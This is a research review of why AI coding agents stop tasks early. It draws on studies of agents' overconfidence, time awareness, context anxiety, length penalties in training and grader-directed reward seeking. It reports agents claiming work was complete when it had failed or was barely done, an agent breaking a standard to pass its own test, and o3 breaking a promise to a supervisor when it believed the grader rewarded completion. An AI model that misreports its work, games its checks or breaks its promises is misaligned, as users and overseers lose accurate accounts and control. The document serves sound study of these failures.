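Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 repairs from SWE-bench Pro, a set of substantial changes to real software. They then asked separate copies of the same model how likely each attempt was to succeed. They showed one copy only the task and the existing code. They showed others the attempt at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, and another the finished patch without the work that led to it. In another version, they told the copy reviewing the patch to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

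| Average estimated chance of success | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% of the way through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Finished patch, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

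In ordinary reviews of finished patches, agents overestimated success by 34 to 55 percentage points. Their estimates also barely distinguished good patches from bad ones. Depending on the model, a random successful patch received a higher estimate than a random failed one only 51–58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that judged its work this poorly and stopped once the work seemed correct would often stop with a failed patch.

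Estimates of success fell as the attempts went on, but by about the same amount in attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed, so the drop would not help an agent decide when to keep working. The estimates rose again for the finished patch, in Claude's case from 17% to 61%. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. In one repair, the copy given only the task estimated a 45% chance of success because finding the right setting name without outside documentation seemed unlikely. The copy given the patch estimated 82%, but that patch failed.

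Telling the agents to look for bugs lowered their estimates by 12 to 15 points. GPT's estimates fell as much for correct patches as for faulty ones, so the instruction made it more cautious but no better at spotting failures. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for faulty patches, but with 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

These estimates come from asking a model to judge an attempt. The agent that did the work may have judged it differently when it stopped, or may not have judged it at all.

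Models were also overconfident in other experiments, but their confidence changed in different ways as they worked. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, and that several leading models became more so as they progressed through tasks with many steps. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on tasks in a physical environment. Before they began, the models generally expected near-complete success. As they worked, their predictions of the final outcome became more accurate, but their judgments of how much they had already done became less accurate. Progress may be harder to judge later in a task because the agent has to check whether its latest actions worked and whether its earlier results still hold, while early on it can correctly report that almost nothing is finished. When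 the task ended, the models still overestimated how much they had completed.

Barkan and colleagues also provide the best evidence that such beliefs affect what a model does. They let models choose whether to take on tasks when failure carried a penalty. The choices were roughly rational given each model's estimate of its chances, but those estimates were too optimistic, so many choices were poor. After seeing some of their own failures, some models became less overconfident and chose better, while others did not change. This supports the idea that correcting a belief can change an agent's decision, but the models in the experiment only decided whether to start a task, not when to stop.

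### Self-scores and working time

If agents stop because they overrate their work, the size of the error should be related to the length of the run. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) recorded both in early experiments on ProgramBench, a benchmark that gives an agent a compiled program and its documentation. The agent must rewrite the program from scratch without internet access, and its score is the share of hidden tests that the new program passes. The runs had no time limit.

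In the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both overrated their scores by about 20 percentage points on average, and their ratings had little to do with how well they did on each task. Yet Opus 4.8 worked for an average of 85 minutes and GPT-5.5 for 17.5. If overrating determined when they stopped, their times should have been more similar. The nearly fivefold difference is large, although minutes are only a rough measure of effort because the models and their harnesses run at different speeds.

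A later experiment with newer models fits the prediction better. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overrated its work, giving itself a score in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50%. It usually stopped after about half an hour and passed an average of 82.0% of the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. It worked for a median of 93 minutes and passed 96.8% of the tests.

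The researchers asked for self-ratings differently in the two experiments. In the first, the task instructions required the agent to print a score before it stopped, "estimated from your own sense of effort", which could mean how hard it had tried. In the second, they asked "How well did you do?" after the run had ended. Asking afterward might suggest that something is wrong with the work and so lower the rating. Because the question and its timing changed along with the model, the experiments can't show that Opus 5 judges itself more harshly than Opus 4.8 did.

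Opus 5 also had little room to overrate itself. It passed 96.8% of the tests, so even if it gave itself 100 every time, it would overrate its average score by only 3.2 points. Opus 5 may therefore have worked longer for some other reason and scored higher as a result, which would make its modest self-ratings an effect of the long runs rather than their cause.

Some agents also stop when they know the work is poor. In one ProgramBench task, two models had to rewrite the PHP interpreter. Both recognised that the attempt had gone badly, but they rated their programs at around 70% when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%. They still had a reason to continue, because they believed about 30% of the work was missing. Overrating the result therefore doesn't fully explain why they stopped.

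### Stopping with known gaps

A much larger set of final reports shows how often this happens. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine models 69 software projects, each made up of 5 to 15 successive requests. In one project, the agent has to write an interpreter for the Lua programming language and then upgrade it through four later versions of the language. Each request is a step with its own time limit of two to four hours, and the agent builds on the code it wrote in earlier steps.

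Only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used 24–37% of the time and left 77 to 93 minutes unused. Zeng and colleagues classified 2,157 final reports to find out how the agents accounted for stopping:

| Final report in failed steps | Share |
|---|---|
| Reported the step as complete and named no gap | 52% |
| Named failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway | 26% |
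| Gave the time budget as a reason for stopping | 3% |
| No final report | 19% |

The 52% that reported their work complete fit the explanation, although such a report doesn't prove that the agent believed it. The 26% count against the explanation, because these agents could name specific defects and so did not think the work was finished. They stopped with a median of 66 minutes left. They may still have misjudged something else, such as their chance of fixing the defects in that time or how much the defects mattered.

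Models that report the gaps in their work more often do not necessarily use their remaining time. Claude Opus 5.5 named gaps in 68% of its failed steps and Claude Fable 5.1 in 52%, compared with at most 37% for any other model. Their reports were more informative as a result, but both models still stopped with time left and steps unfinished.

Completion reports are weak evidence of success. When an agent reported completion and named no shortcoming, the step had failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Opus 5.5's reports were more useful, since 26% of its steps with such a report failed, compared with 43% of all its steps. For Grok 4.7 the figures were 82% and 86%, so its reports were almost useless.

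Zeng and colleagues compared passing and failing attempts by the same model at the same step and found that both lasted about equally long, with a median ratio of 1.05. Agents that could recognise failing work might spend longer on it, so this result fits the idea that agents stop when the work seems complete to them, whether or not it is.

In many failures the agent had seen evidence of the fault and dismissed it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that its program returned "not a number" where the documentation specified zero. It accepted the result because the code it had inherited did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left. Qwen 3.8 Max was building a mail server and had the official standard in its workspace. It violated the standard by reversing the order of two items in a command so that the program would pass a test it had written itself.

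Anthropic observed similar behaviour when it used Claude to review applications that another agent had built. In early runs, Claude found genuine problems, then decided they weren't serious and approved the work. Agents reviewing their own work praised it confidently even when a person could see it was mediocre, especially in design, where no test could show that they were wrong. More information might not help an agent that finds real problems and then dismisses them.

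### Forecasts and the half-hour stop

Misjudging time could also end a run early. An agent that expects a task to take ten minutes may stop after ten minutes because that seems long enough.

The main AgentTime experiments covered 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including science questions, office work, programming and machine-learning research. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko first asked each of three agents how many minutes a task would take it. They then gave the task to a fresh session with no time limit and measured how long it worked:

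| Agent | Median forecast | Median time worked | Forecasts that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% |

Sol's forecasts were about three times too long on average, whereas people usually underestimate how long their own tasks will take. An agent that used such an overestimate to decide when to stop would work longer, so these errors can't explain early stops. *BAGEN* found underestimates instead, but it asked models during a run how much more they needed to finish, not how long a whole task would take.

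The agents in the main experiment did not see their forecasts while they worked, because the forecast and the task took place in separate sessions. In the first ProgramBench experiment, the agent had to write its forecast as the first line of its output before starting the task, so the forecast was in its context throughout. GPT-5.5 forecast an average of 72 minutes but stopped after an average of 17.5, and it apparently did not treat the difference as a sign that it had missed something.

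On ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped after about thirty minutes, almost regardless of how complex the program was. Opus 5's running time varied much more with the task. Sol's similar stopping times suggest that it was not judging how much of each program remained to be built.

Sol's thirty-minute stop looks more like a habit on one kind of task than a general limit. Its median time on the 222 more varied tasks was only six minutes, and it worked far longer when instructed to. A habit could also lead an agent to overrate its work, if it writes its usual favourable summary after doing the usual amount of work.

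### Elapsed time and the clock

An AutoLab agent that wrongly believed its time was almost up would probably show some sign of it, but Zheng and colleagues found very few such signs. Agents checked the clock in only 10.1% of runs, and only 3.4% of closing messages from runs that the agent ended itself mentioned time. Far more of those messages claimed that the agent had reached an optimum or a similar limit, a claim that appeared in only 5.8% of closing messages from runs that used the whole budget. *Multi-step SWE* found that agents cited the time budget in a similar share of failed steps, 3%, on different tasks and with mostly newer models.

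Agents may leave some of their reasons for stopping out of their closing messages, so these percentages may undercount what influenced them. But an agent that thought it had run out of time would have little reason to leave that out, since it would excuse the unfinished work. Mistaken beliefs about the deadline therefore probably cause few of these stops.

A weaker version of the explanation could be that agents stop because they don't know how much time is left. Xu and colleagues attribute both the very early stops and the timeouts in their AutoLab runs to a lack of time awareness. The agents rarely checked the clock, which seems to support this. But an agent can tell roughly how long it has worked without checking a clock, because the files it creates have timestamps and many programs print how long they took to run.

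Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured how well agents can use these clues. They took finished runs of 23 tasks and asked the agent how long each run had taken. With the session's ordinary record and tools available, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. After the researchers removed timestamps and other references to time, Sol's typical error grew to a factor of 5.38, so it might estimate a ten-minute run at 54 minutes or at less than two minutes. The errors of Fable 5.1 and Astra grew to a factor of about 2.6. Most of the increase for Sol and Astra came from short science questions. Without those questions, all three agents were off by a factor of two or less.

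The information an agent needs is therefore usually available, and agents can find it when someone asks, but in an ordinary run nobody does. *PostTrainBench* also gave agents the time limit and a script that reported the time remaining, and most still finished hours early. An agent that never considers the remaining time is failing to use a fact it could easily find out, rather than holding a false belief about it. Correcting its estimates would not by itself make it use them.

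### Working for a requested time

In another part of AgentTime, agents had instructions to work on a task "for a full" number of minutes or hours. Each agent attempted each task three times, with each requested time typically four times the previous one, such as 5, 20 and 80 minutes. The agents could check the time during a run and could finish early.

GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, compared with 39% for Sol and 4% for Fable 5.1. When asked to work for the longest time requested on each task, Fable stopped early in 89% of runs, typically after about 30% of the requested time.

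To measure how much the request mattered, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko compared runs of the same task and fitted the relationship

T ∝ R^β,

where R is the requested time and T is the time the agent worked. An agent that follows the request in proportion has a β of 1, and one that ignores it has a β of 0. The values were 0.24 for Fable, 0.58 for Sol and 0.90 for Astra. When the request grew by a factor of 16, Fable therefore worked about 1.9 times as long, Sol 5.0 times and Astra 12.1 times.

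Fable did make an error about time. It tended to think before checking the clock and to count the requested time from that first check. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after fifteen. This error makes runs too long, so it can't explain why Fable stopped early on long requests.

The kind of task explains more of Fable's behaviour. Its β was 0.77 on five benchmarks with open-ended work, such as optimising a program or training a model, and 0.16 on the other thirteen. Fable seems to have used the extra time mainly on tasks where it could find more to do. On some open-ended tasks, it still stopped well before the requested time. On one optimisation problem, it worked for 3.6 minutes when asked for 10, 12 when asked for 40, and 61 when asked for 150.

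Astra kept time much better, but it did not always keep working. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 49 of its on-time runs on tasks other than question answering. In 11, Astra was still changing the result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work. In the other 14, it appeared to finish and then ran a command to wait until time was up. Astra knew how much time was left in those 14 runs but found nothing more to do, so knowing the remaining time is separate from deciding that the work is done.

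That decision may often have been right. When agents were asked to work for the longest time set for a task rather than the shortest, typically 16 times as long, the score stayed the same on nearly two thirds of the tasks and rose on only about a quarter. Many of the tasks were questions with one correct answer, where more work could add little. But when scores did rise, the gain could be large. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for 60.

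Fable had worked in Claude Code and Astra in Codex, so the harness might have caused the difference between them. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses on 34 tasks. Fable's β rose from 0.07 in Claude Code to 0.23 in Codex, and Astra's fell from 0.92 in Codex to 0.78 in Claude Code. Changing the model therefore shifted β by about 0.7, while changing the harness shifted it by about 0.15. The swapped runs also used a different service provider, but a check on some of the questions suggested that this had little effect on β.

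The harness had a larger effect on how agents worked within a run. In the project's early tests, GPT-5.6 took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex. Fable ran for a median of 1.7 times as long in Codex as in Claude Code, and on the questions it wrote more without answering more of them correctly. Turn counts and run times are therefore poor guides to an agent's persistence unless the harness stays the same.

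### Context anxiety

A few agents have stopped because they misjudged the limit of their context window rather than their remaining time. Anthropic uses the term "context anxiety" for models that start wrapping up as they approach what they judge to be the end of the window. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

In an early report, *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), Cognition explains that it had to redesign its coding agent, Devin, because the new model worked differently from earlier ones. *The model that learned to worry*, by fischerafael, recounts that Cognition saw the model take shortcuts and finish tasks prematurely when it seemed to estimate that its context window was nearly full. The model gave precise figures for how many tokens it had left, but they were consistently too low. As part of its remedy, Cognition enabled a version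 of the model with a one-million-token window.

This case fits the explanation best because the agent had a false belief about a specific limit, the belief would lead it to stop early, and its behaviour matched the belief.

Anthropic's remedy for Sonnet 4.5 was the context reset. The harness clears the entire context window and starts a fresh agent, which receives a file from the old agent describing the state of the work and the next steps. The more usual method, compaction, summarizes older material and lets the same agent continue. Anthropic found that compaction alone was not enough for Sonnet 4.5 on long tasks, and that resets were essential.

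According to Anthropic, an agent continues in a shortened version of the same conversation after compaction, so its tendency to wrap up early can persist. A fresh agent starts with a nearly empty context window and has no reason to think it is about to run out of room.

Resets may also have helped by avoiding the loss of coherence that Anthropic found in models as the window fills. The handoff file also lists what remains to be done, which could keep an agent working regardless of how much of its window it estimated was left. Anthropic gives no figures that would separate these effects. But resets also use more tokens, slow the run down and lose any information that the old agent leaves out of the file.

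Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour disappeared when the company switched to Claude Opus 4.5 in the same harness, and calls the resets "dead weight". Anthropic's longer account says only that the behaviour was largely removed. The company then dropped the resets and let Opus 4.5 build whole applications in one continuous session, with ordinary compaction.

Early stopping did not disappear with it, since Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, still ended most of its AutoLab runs itself.

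## Whether training rewards short episodes

An agent can judge its work and its time correctly and still stop early if training has rewarded it for stopping. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. An episode is one attempt, from the instruction to the reward.

In most reinforcement learning outside language models, the environment ends the episode, for example when a player loses a game. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that a language model ends its own response, so the length of an episode depends on the model's behaviour. Training can therefore reinforce the action of stopping. Many training methods run a group of attempts at the same task and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. They make every action in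 an above-average attempt more likely, including the one that ended it.

### Pass-or-fail rewards

Coding agents often train on repair tasks that earn 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this reward to train small models. The reward gives an agent no reason to improve a patch that already passes, and a slight reason to leave it alone, since another edit might break it. But it gives no reason to hurry either, because a passing attempt earns the same after 20 steps as after 90. A pure pass-or-fail reward could cause early stopping on open-ended tasks only if the agent learned to finish once its work passes and kept that habit on tasks where more work would raise the score.

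Weak tests strengthen the pressure to do less. Liu and colleagues audited 17,861 training tasks whose tests failed the broken program and passed the official fix. In 5,351 of them, a plausible but wrong patch, written from the task description alone, still earned the full reward. On such a task, a model that submits its first plausible patch earns as much as one that investigates further. Training with stronger tests improved performance on new tasks, although the model appeared to master fewer of the training tasks. That comparison measured success, not how long the agents worked.

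Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, observed a model learning to work less. They trained it to judge whether coding-contest programs were correct and let it run its own tests before answering. In one training run, the reward depended only on the verdict. Because 85% of the training programs were faulty, always answering "faulty" would earn the reward 85% of the time. Over the run, average tool calls per attempt fell from 4.9 to below one, and the share of attempts with no tool calls rose from 45% to above 70%. The reward went up, but accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

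Deng and colleagues then made the reward depend on evidence. A correct "faulty" verdict earned only 0.05 by itself, while an input that made the program fail earned 0.75. The model trained this way found such an input for 62.7% of the faulty programs, compared with 40.6% before training. The verdict-only result shows that a model will drop useful work if the reward doesn't depend on it. But that result comes from a single run in which guessing earned an unusually high reward, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

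*LexiHorizon* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that search for information. It argues that rewarding only the answer gives successful agents little incentive to keep exploring, so it adds a small, capped bonus for tool calls. An attempt receives the bonus only if its answer also earned some reward.

### Penalties on length

Long episodes make training slow and expensive. When Deng and colleagues trained their model without a length penalty, its median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens in 50 training steps. The share of attempts they had to abandon, nearly always because time ran out, rose from 13.6% to 26.6%. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for length from the reward.

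Suppose that a pass earns 1 point and each step costs 0.001. An agent has a patch with an 80% chance of passing, and 50 more steps would raise that to 83%. The expected gain is smaller than the cost:

0.83 − 0.80 = 0.03, but 50 × 0.001 = 0.05.

Continuing lowers the expected reward by 0.02, so training favours stopping. The extra steps would pay only if each cost less than 0.0006.

A user may value the same steps differently. If a correct repair is worth $500 to the user and each step costs 10 cents, the 50 steps cost $5 and add $15 of expected value. The training penalty was equivalent to charging this user 50 cents a step. A fixed penalty trains the model on a single cost per step, regardless of each user's actual cost.

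A length penalty also changes what the model learns from tasks it usually passes. If each attempt has an 80% chance of passing, all eight attempts in a group pass about 17% of the time. Under a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns nothing from such a group because no attempt scores above the average. With a length penalty, the rewards differ only because of length, so the model learns to be brief.

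The same happens on tasks so hard that every attempt fails, because the attempt that gives up first scores highest. Liu and colleagues warn that under a length penalty, an agent that exits after two turns can score better than one that makes an honest effort and fails after a hundred. To prevent this, they give malformed or cut-off attempts a reward of −1. But an agent that properly submits a hopeless patch after two turns would still score 0, the same as an honest failure before any length penalty. Their main training run had no length penalty, so the warning rests on reasoning about incentives, not on behavior they observed in that run.

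Deng and colleagues measured the effect of a real penalty on long attempts, designed to spare failures and rare successes. An attempt lost 0.6 points only if it earned at least 0.9, at least a quarter of its group shared the top score, and it was longer than about three quarters of those top-scoring attempts. With this penalty always on, the median response fell from 25,900 tokens to 17,200 and then to 12,900. The model's success at breaking faulty programs peaked at 62.3% when the median was 17,200 tokens, then fell to 59.1% as the median number of turns dropped from 10 to 7.

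The first cut in length therefore seems to have removed mostly waste, while the second coincided with worse results. The loss of about three percentage points is small and comes from one comparison, but it's direct evidence that a length penalty can make an agent take fewer steps than it should. Deng and colleagues responded by switching the penalty on and off during training.

Other penalties are less directly connected to early stopping. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents with a penalty that reaches its maximum when a single turn exceeds 2,048 tokens. An agent can avoid it by writing less in each turn, without taking fewer turns. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tests a penalty from a published recipe called DAPO, with a limit of 14,000 tokens. The penalty on a correct answer is zero up to 12,000 tokens and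 then rises to a full point at the limit, so it does not reward a model for stopping after a fifth of its budget.

### Step limits and longer training

Training software also has to cut off each attempt at some point. Liu and colleagues allow 100 turns and 131,072 tokens, and an agent that reaches either limit without submitting scores zero. This makes it risky to keep working on a finished draft. Suppose again that more work would raise the chance of passing from 80% to 83%, but with a 5% chance of hitting the limit before submitting. The chance of success if the agent keeps working is then 0.95 × 0.83, or about 79%, so submitting now is slightly better. An agent that can't tell exactly how close the limit is might learn to leave a wide margin. If it kept that habit under a much longer limit, it could leave hours unused.

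A hard limit doesn't always have that effect, though. *DLER* (2025) gave zero reward to answers that exceeded a length limit. The model quickly shortened its answers early in training, then gradually lengthened them until they reached the limit.

The most direct test of episode length is *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025), which trained agents to carry out tasks on websites, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Agents trained with a limit of five steps often stopped too early, even when they later had far more steps available. Agents trained with a limit of 20 steps ran longer but learned slowly. Because the study varied the limit itself, it is good evidence that short training episodes can cause early stopping.

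The experiment's web tasks are much shorter than an all-day engineering task, however. Most need about six steps, so a five-step limit prevents agents from finishing many of them, and training can reward only the quick solutions. A limit that leaves enough time for the whole task might not teach the same habit.

Shen and colleagues addressed this by starting with a low limit and raising it during training. The resulting agent improved on the untrained model by 9% and 8% on two sets of web tasks. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) also raises the limit in stages, so that the agent first learns simple tasks efficiently and then has room to plan and backtrack. In experiments with simulated apps, however, *Elastic Horizon* (2026) found that success rose with the number of steps allowed in training and then levelled off.

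*KLong* (2026) extends this approach to runs too long for the model to read at once. It splits a stronger model's recorded runs into overlapping pieces, each of which keeps the beginning of the run, and trains a model to imitate them. It then uses reinforcement learning with progressively longer time limits. The trained model has 106 billion parameters and beat Kimi K2 Thinking, which is roughly ten times larger, by 11.28% on PaperBench, the set of paper-replication tasks. The agent may have scored higher because it worked for longer, but better technical skill could also explain the result.

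Imitation alone can change how persistent an agent is. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on the same recorded runs but cut the recordings off at different lengths. They then gave each copy eight attempts at every task in a benchmark:

| Recordings cut off at | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Training time |
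|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 78 | 24 | 10 hours |
| 8,192 tokens | 97 | 25 | 22 hours |
| 12,288 tokens | 111 | 29 | 35 hours |
| 16,384 tokens | 110 | 26 | 51 hours |

Dang and colleagues report that the shortest cut-off caused agents to stop too early and the longest caused them to continue unnecessarily. One likely reason for the early stopping is that truncated training recordings include the agent's finish only when the run was short. They may also include few examples of an agent recovering from a mistake late in a run. Successful runs in which the agent recovered from a failure rose from 61 with the shortest cut-off to 82 with the third.

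Training on longer recordings did not always produce longer runs. The model trained with the 12,288-token cut-off had the shortest successful runs of the four, averaging 10.8 rounds, compared with 12.7 for the longest cut-off. The less capable models may therefore look persistent partly because they are inefficient.

### Learning what the grader rewards

A model could also learn to stop early by learning to predict what a grader will check. Fu attributes coding agents' early stops to this kind of reward seeking, which means acting on a belief about what the grader rewards. In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research published a way to measure reward seeking and applied it to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model, which had been trained for capability but not for safety.

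Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what the model believed about its grader and observed whether its behaviour changed too. They did this by training the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts, that presented the grader's preference as fact. They didn't state the preference in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved it or recognised a test.

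One copy of the model trained on documents in which the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. A second copy trained on the reverse. The styles were equally correct, such as single or double quotation marks. For a given style f, the researchers calculated

R(grader prefers f, users prefer the other) − R(grader prefers the other, users prefer f),

where R is the share of programs written in style f. A positive result means that the model sided with the grader. The opposing preference is necessary because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too, and adopt the style to please them. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right one each time.

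Across 14 coding evaluations, o3's tendency to side with the grader increased during training. When the documents put two other parties in conflict, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little. Another test measured whether the model would keep a required promise to a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, when it could complete its task only by using that tool.

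| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, describes a similar change in a test where the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

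The experiment gives causal evidence that beliefs about the grader affect what the model does, and the comparison of versions suggests that reinforcement learning strengthened the effect. But Højmark and colleagues did not measure when agents stop, and they limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Reward seeking could also lengthen a run, because an agent that believes the grader rewards every improvement has a reason to continue. So reward seeking leads to early stopping only if the agent expects a shallow check.

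Fu found that expectation in agents' written reasoning, but the claim that it causes most early stops is a practitioner's inference. Some of Fu's evidence points the other way. In an OpenAI study that Fu cites, capability training raised the share of responses that mentioned being evaluated from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share stayed at zero in capability tests, which are closer to ordinary engineering work. A model can expect an evaluation without writing it down, so this result doesn't rule out Fu's explanation. Fu also reports, without figures, that better examples for imitation training can greatly reduce early stopping.

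The same method could directly test whether reward seeking causes early stopping. One copy of an agent would train on documents describing graders that run only a few basic tests, and another on documents describing graders that keep rewarding improvements. If reward seeking is the cause, the first copy should end its runs sooner.

### Brevity and the Claude Code complaints

ChatGPT users began complaining about "lazy" models in 2023, according to the *Fortune* article *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026). The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave Nolan a more recent example, in which a user asked Claude Code to work through 80 files and it reported that all 80 were done but had opened only 11. Anthropic has used the term "agentic laziness" for models that stop prematurely, give incomplete answers or cut corners.

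Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human raters had favoured longer answers because they looked more thorough, so models learned to write at length. Long answers cost more, so developers then pushed models to be concise. Singhal thinks pushing too far makes models do less than users ask. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio likewise said that developers train models to avoid using too much computing power. Both men gave informed opinions about incentives, but neither identified a training run that made a particular model stop early.

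The best-documented complaint came in April 2026, when Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, published an audit on GitHub of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become lazy. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik. Claude produced Vanik's own write-up, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), from his data. It covers 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April.

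Until 12 February, the agent read 6.6 files for every edit it made. The ratio fell to 2.8 over the next three and a half weeks and to 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Over the same periods, the share of edits made to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

Vanik also used a stop hook, a rule in the harness that blocks the agent from stopping and prompts it to keep working. The hook searched for phrases such as "good stopping point". It had never fired before 8 March, then fired 173 times in 17 days. Only 18 of those were for premature stopping, while 40 were for asking permission to continue and 73 were for denying responsibility for a problem.

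The earlier count of zero is a poor baseline, because Vanik created the hook in response to the behaviour and added each phrase after an incident. He had also started running many more agents, and recorded requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, so there would be more stops to catch even if the agents behaved as before. The fall in reading per edit is better evidence of a change, since it doesn't depend directly on the number of sessions, but it still comes from one team whose mix of projects was changing.

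Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the wider complaints to three changes in the product. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, replying to the audit on Hacker News as bcherny, had already named an earlier change that could have reduced the model's reasoning. The dates show which changes could have affected Vanik's data:

| Change | In effect in 2026 | Overlap with the audit |
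|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 decides how long to think | From 9 February | About seven weeks |
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | About four weeks |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | About one week |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | None |

Nolan's article connects the instruction to be concise to the laziness in the audit, but the audit's data end two weeks before that instruction took effect. The change of 9 February fits the start of the decline better, and the lower effort setting may have contributed in March. In *PostTrainBench*, GPT-5.3 Codex worked nearly twice as long at high effort as at medium, which supports a role for the effort setting. But the audit can't separate the effects of these two changes from each other or from those of changes in Vanik's own work.

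The conciseness instruction caused harm of its own. It limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and normally to 100 words in its final response. Anthropic tested removing individual instructions and found that this one caused a 3% drop on one quality evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the instruction after four days. The drop in quality does not show that agents stopped sooner.

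All three of Anthropic's changes were to the software around the model, not the model itself. The case shows that product settings can make an agent less thorough, but it is not evidence that training did so. Anthropic also says it used training, among other methods, to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. It does not describe the training or say whether it checked the effect on how long agents run.

### Evidence from leading models

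The clearest evidence that a reward or a step limit in training changes how much an agent does comes from fairly small models. Shen and colleagues trained a model with 12 billion parameters, and Deng and colleagues trained one with 35 billion, on tasks that typically took about ten steps or fewer. Any claim that the same holds for the strongest commercial agents is an inference from these results.

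Some AutoLab results support the idea that training rewards short episodes. GPT-5.5 ended far more of its runs itself than GLM-5.2 did in the same harness, and differences in training are a natural explanation. Agents also tend to stop soon after submitting work. A model might learn to do this if submitting always ended its training episodes, but agents may instead submit because they have already decided to finish.

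If training causes these models to stop early, they have probably learned a rule that depends on the task, such as finishing once the work looks acceptable. Other results rule out the simplest version of the training explanation, that a model learns one fixed duration and always stops there. The FrontierSWE runs that ended early typically lasted more than ten hours. GPT-6 Astra adjusted its working time almost in proportion to the time requested, although it sometimes did so by waiting.

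Developers have not disclosed enough about training to test whether it rewards short episodes. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that published recipes for Kimi, Magistral and MiniMax-M1 penalize length, while those for Qwen3 and GLM-4.1V interrupt long responses. These models are earlier than the ones in the AutoLab study. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published the length penalties, step limits or full mix of graders used to train their commercial models in that study, so outside researchers can't check whether GPT-5.5 was trained on shorter episodes than GLM-5.2, or with a higher penalty per step.

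A developer could test this by training two copies of a strong model that differ only in the length penalty or the episode limit, then running both on AutoLab with the same harness. The developer would need to record how each run ended as well as its score, because a model that learned more from longer episodes could score higher without working any longer.

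## Whether agents lack goal persistence

An agent might correctly judge that its work is unfinished and still stop because nothing keeps it acting on its goal. Goal persistence means continuing to act on an assigned goal without a new prompt. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent wants anything.

Other faults can look like a lack of goal persistence. Suppose an agent in the ten-hour training task stops when its model scores 40 points, though another round of training on better data would have raised the score to 50. If the agent can't prepare better data, it lacks ability. If it believes 40 is the most the model can reach, it has misjudged its work. It lacks goal persistence only if it could prepare the data, expects that to help and stops anyway. The score is the same in all three cases, so to show that an agent lacks persistence, researchers have to establish both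 what it could do and what it knew.

In Zeng and colleagues' study, agents named defects in their final reports in 26% of failed steps and stopped anyway. The reports show only that the agents knew about the defects, since an agent can name a failing test without being able to fix it.

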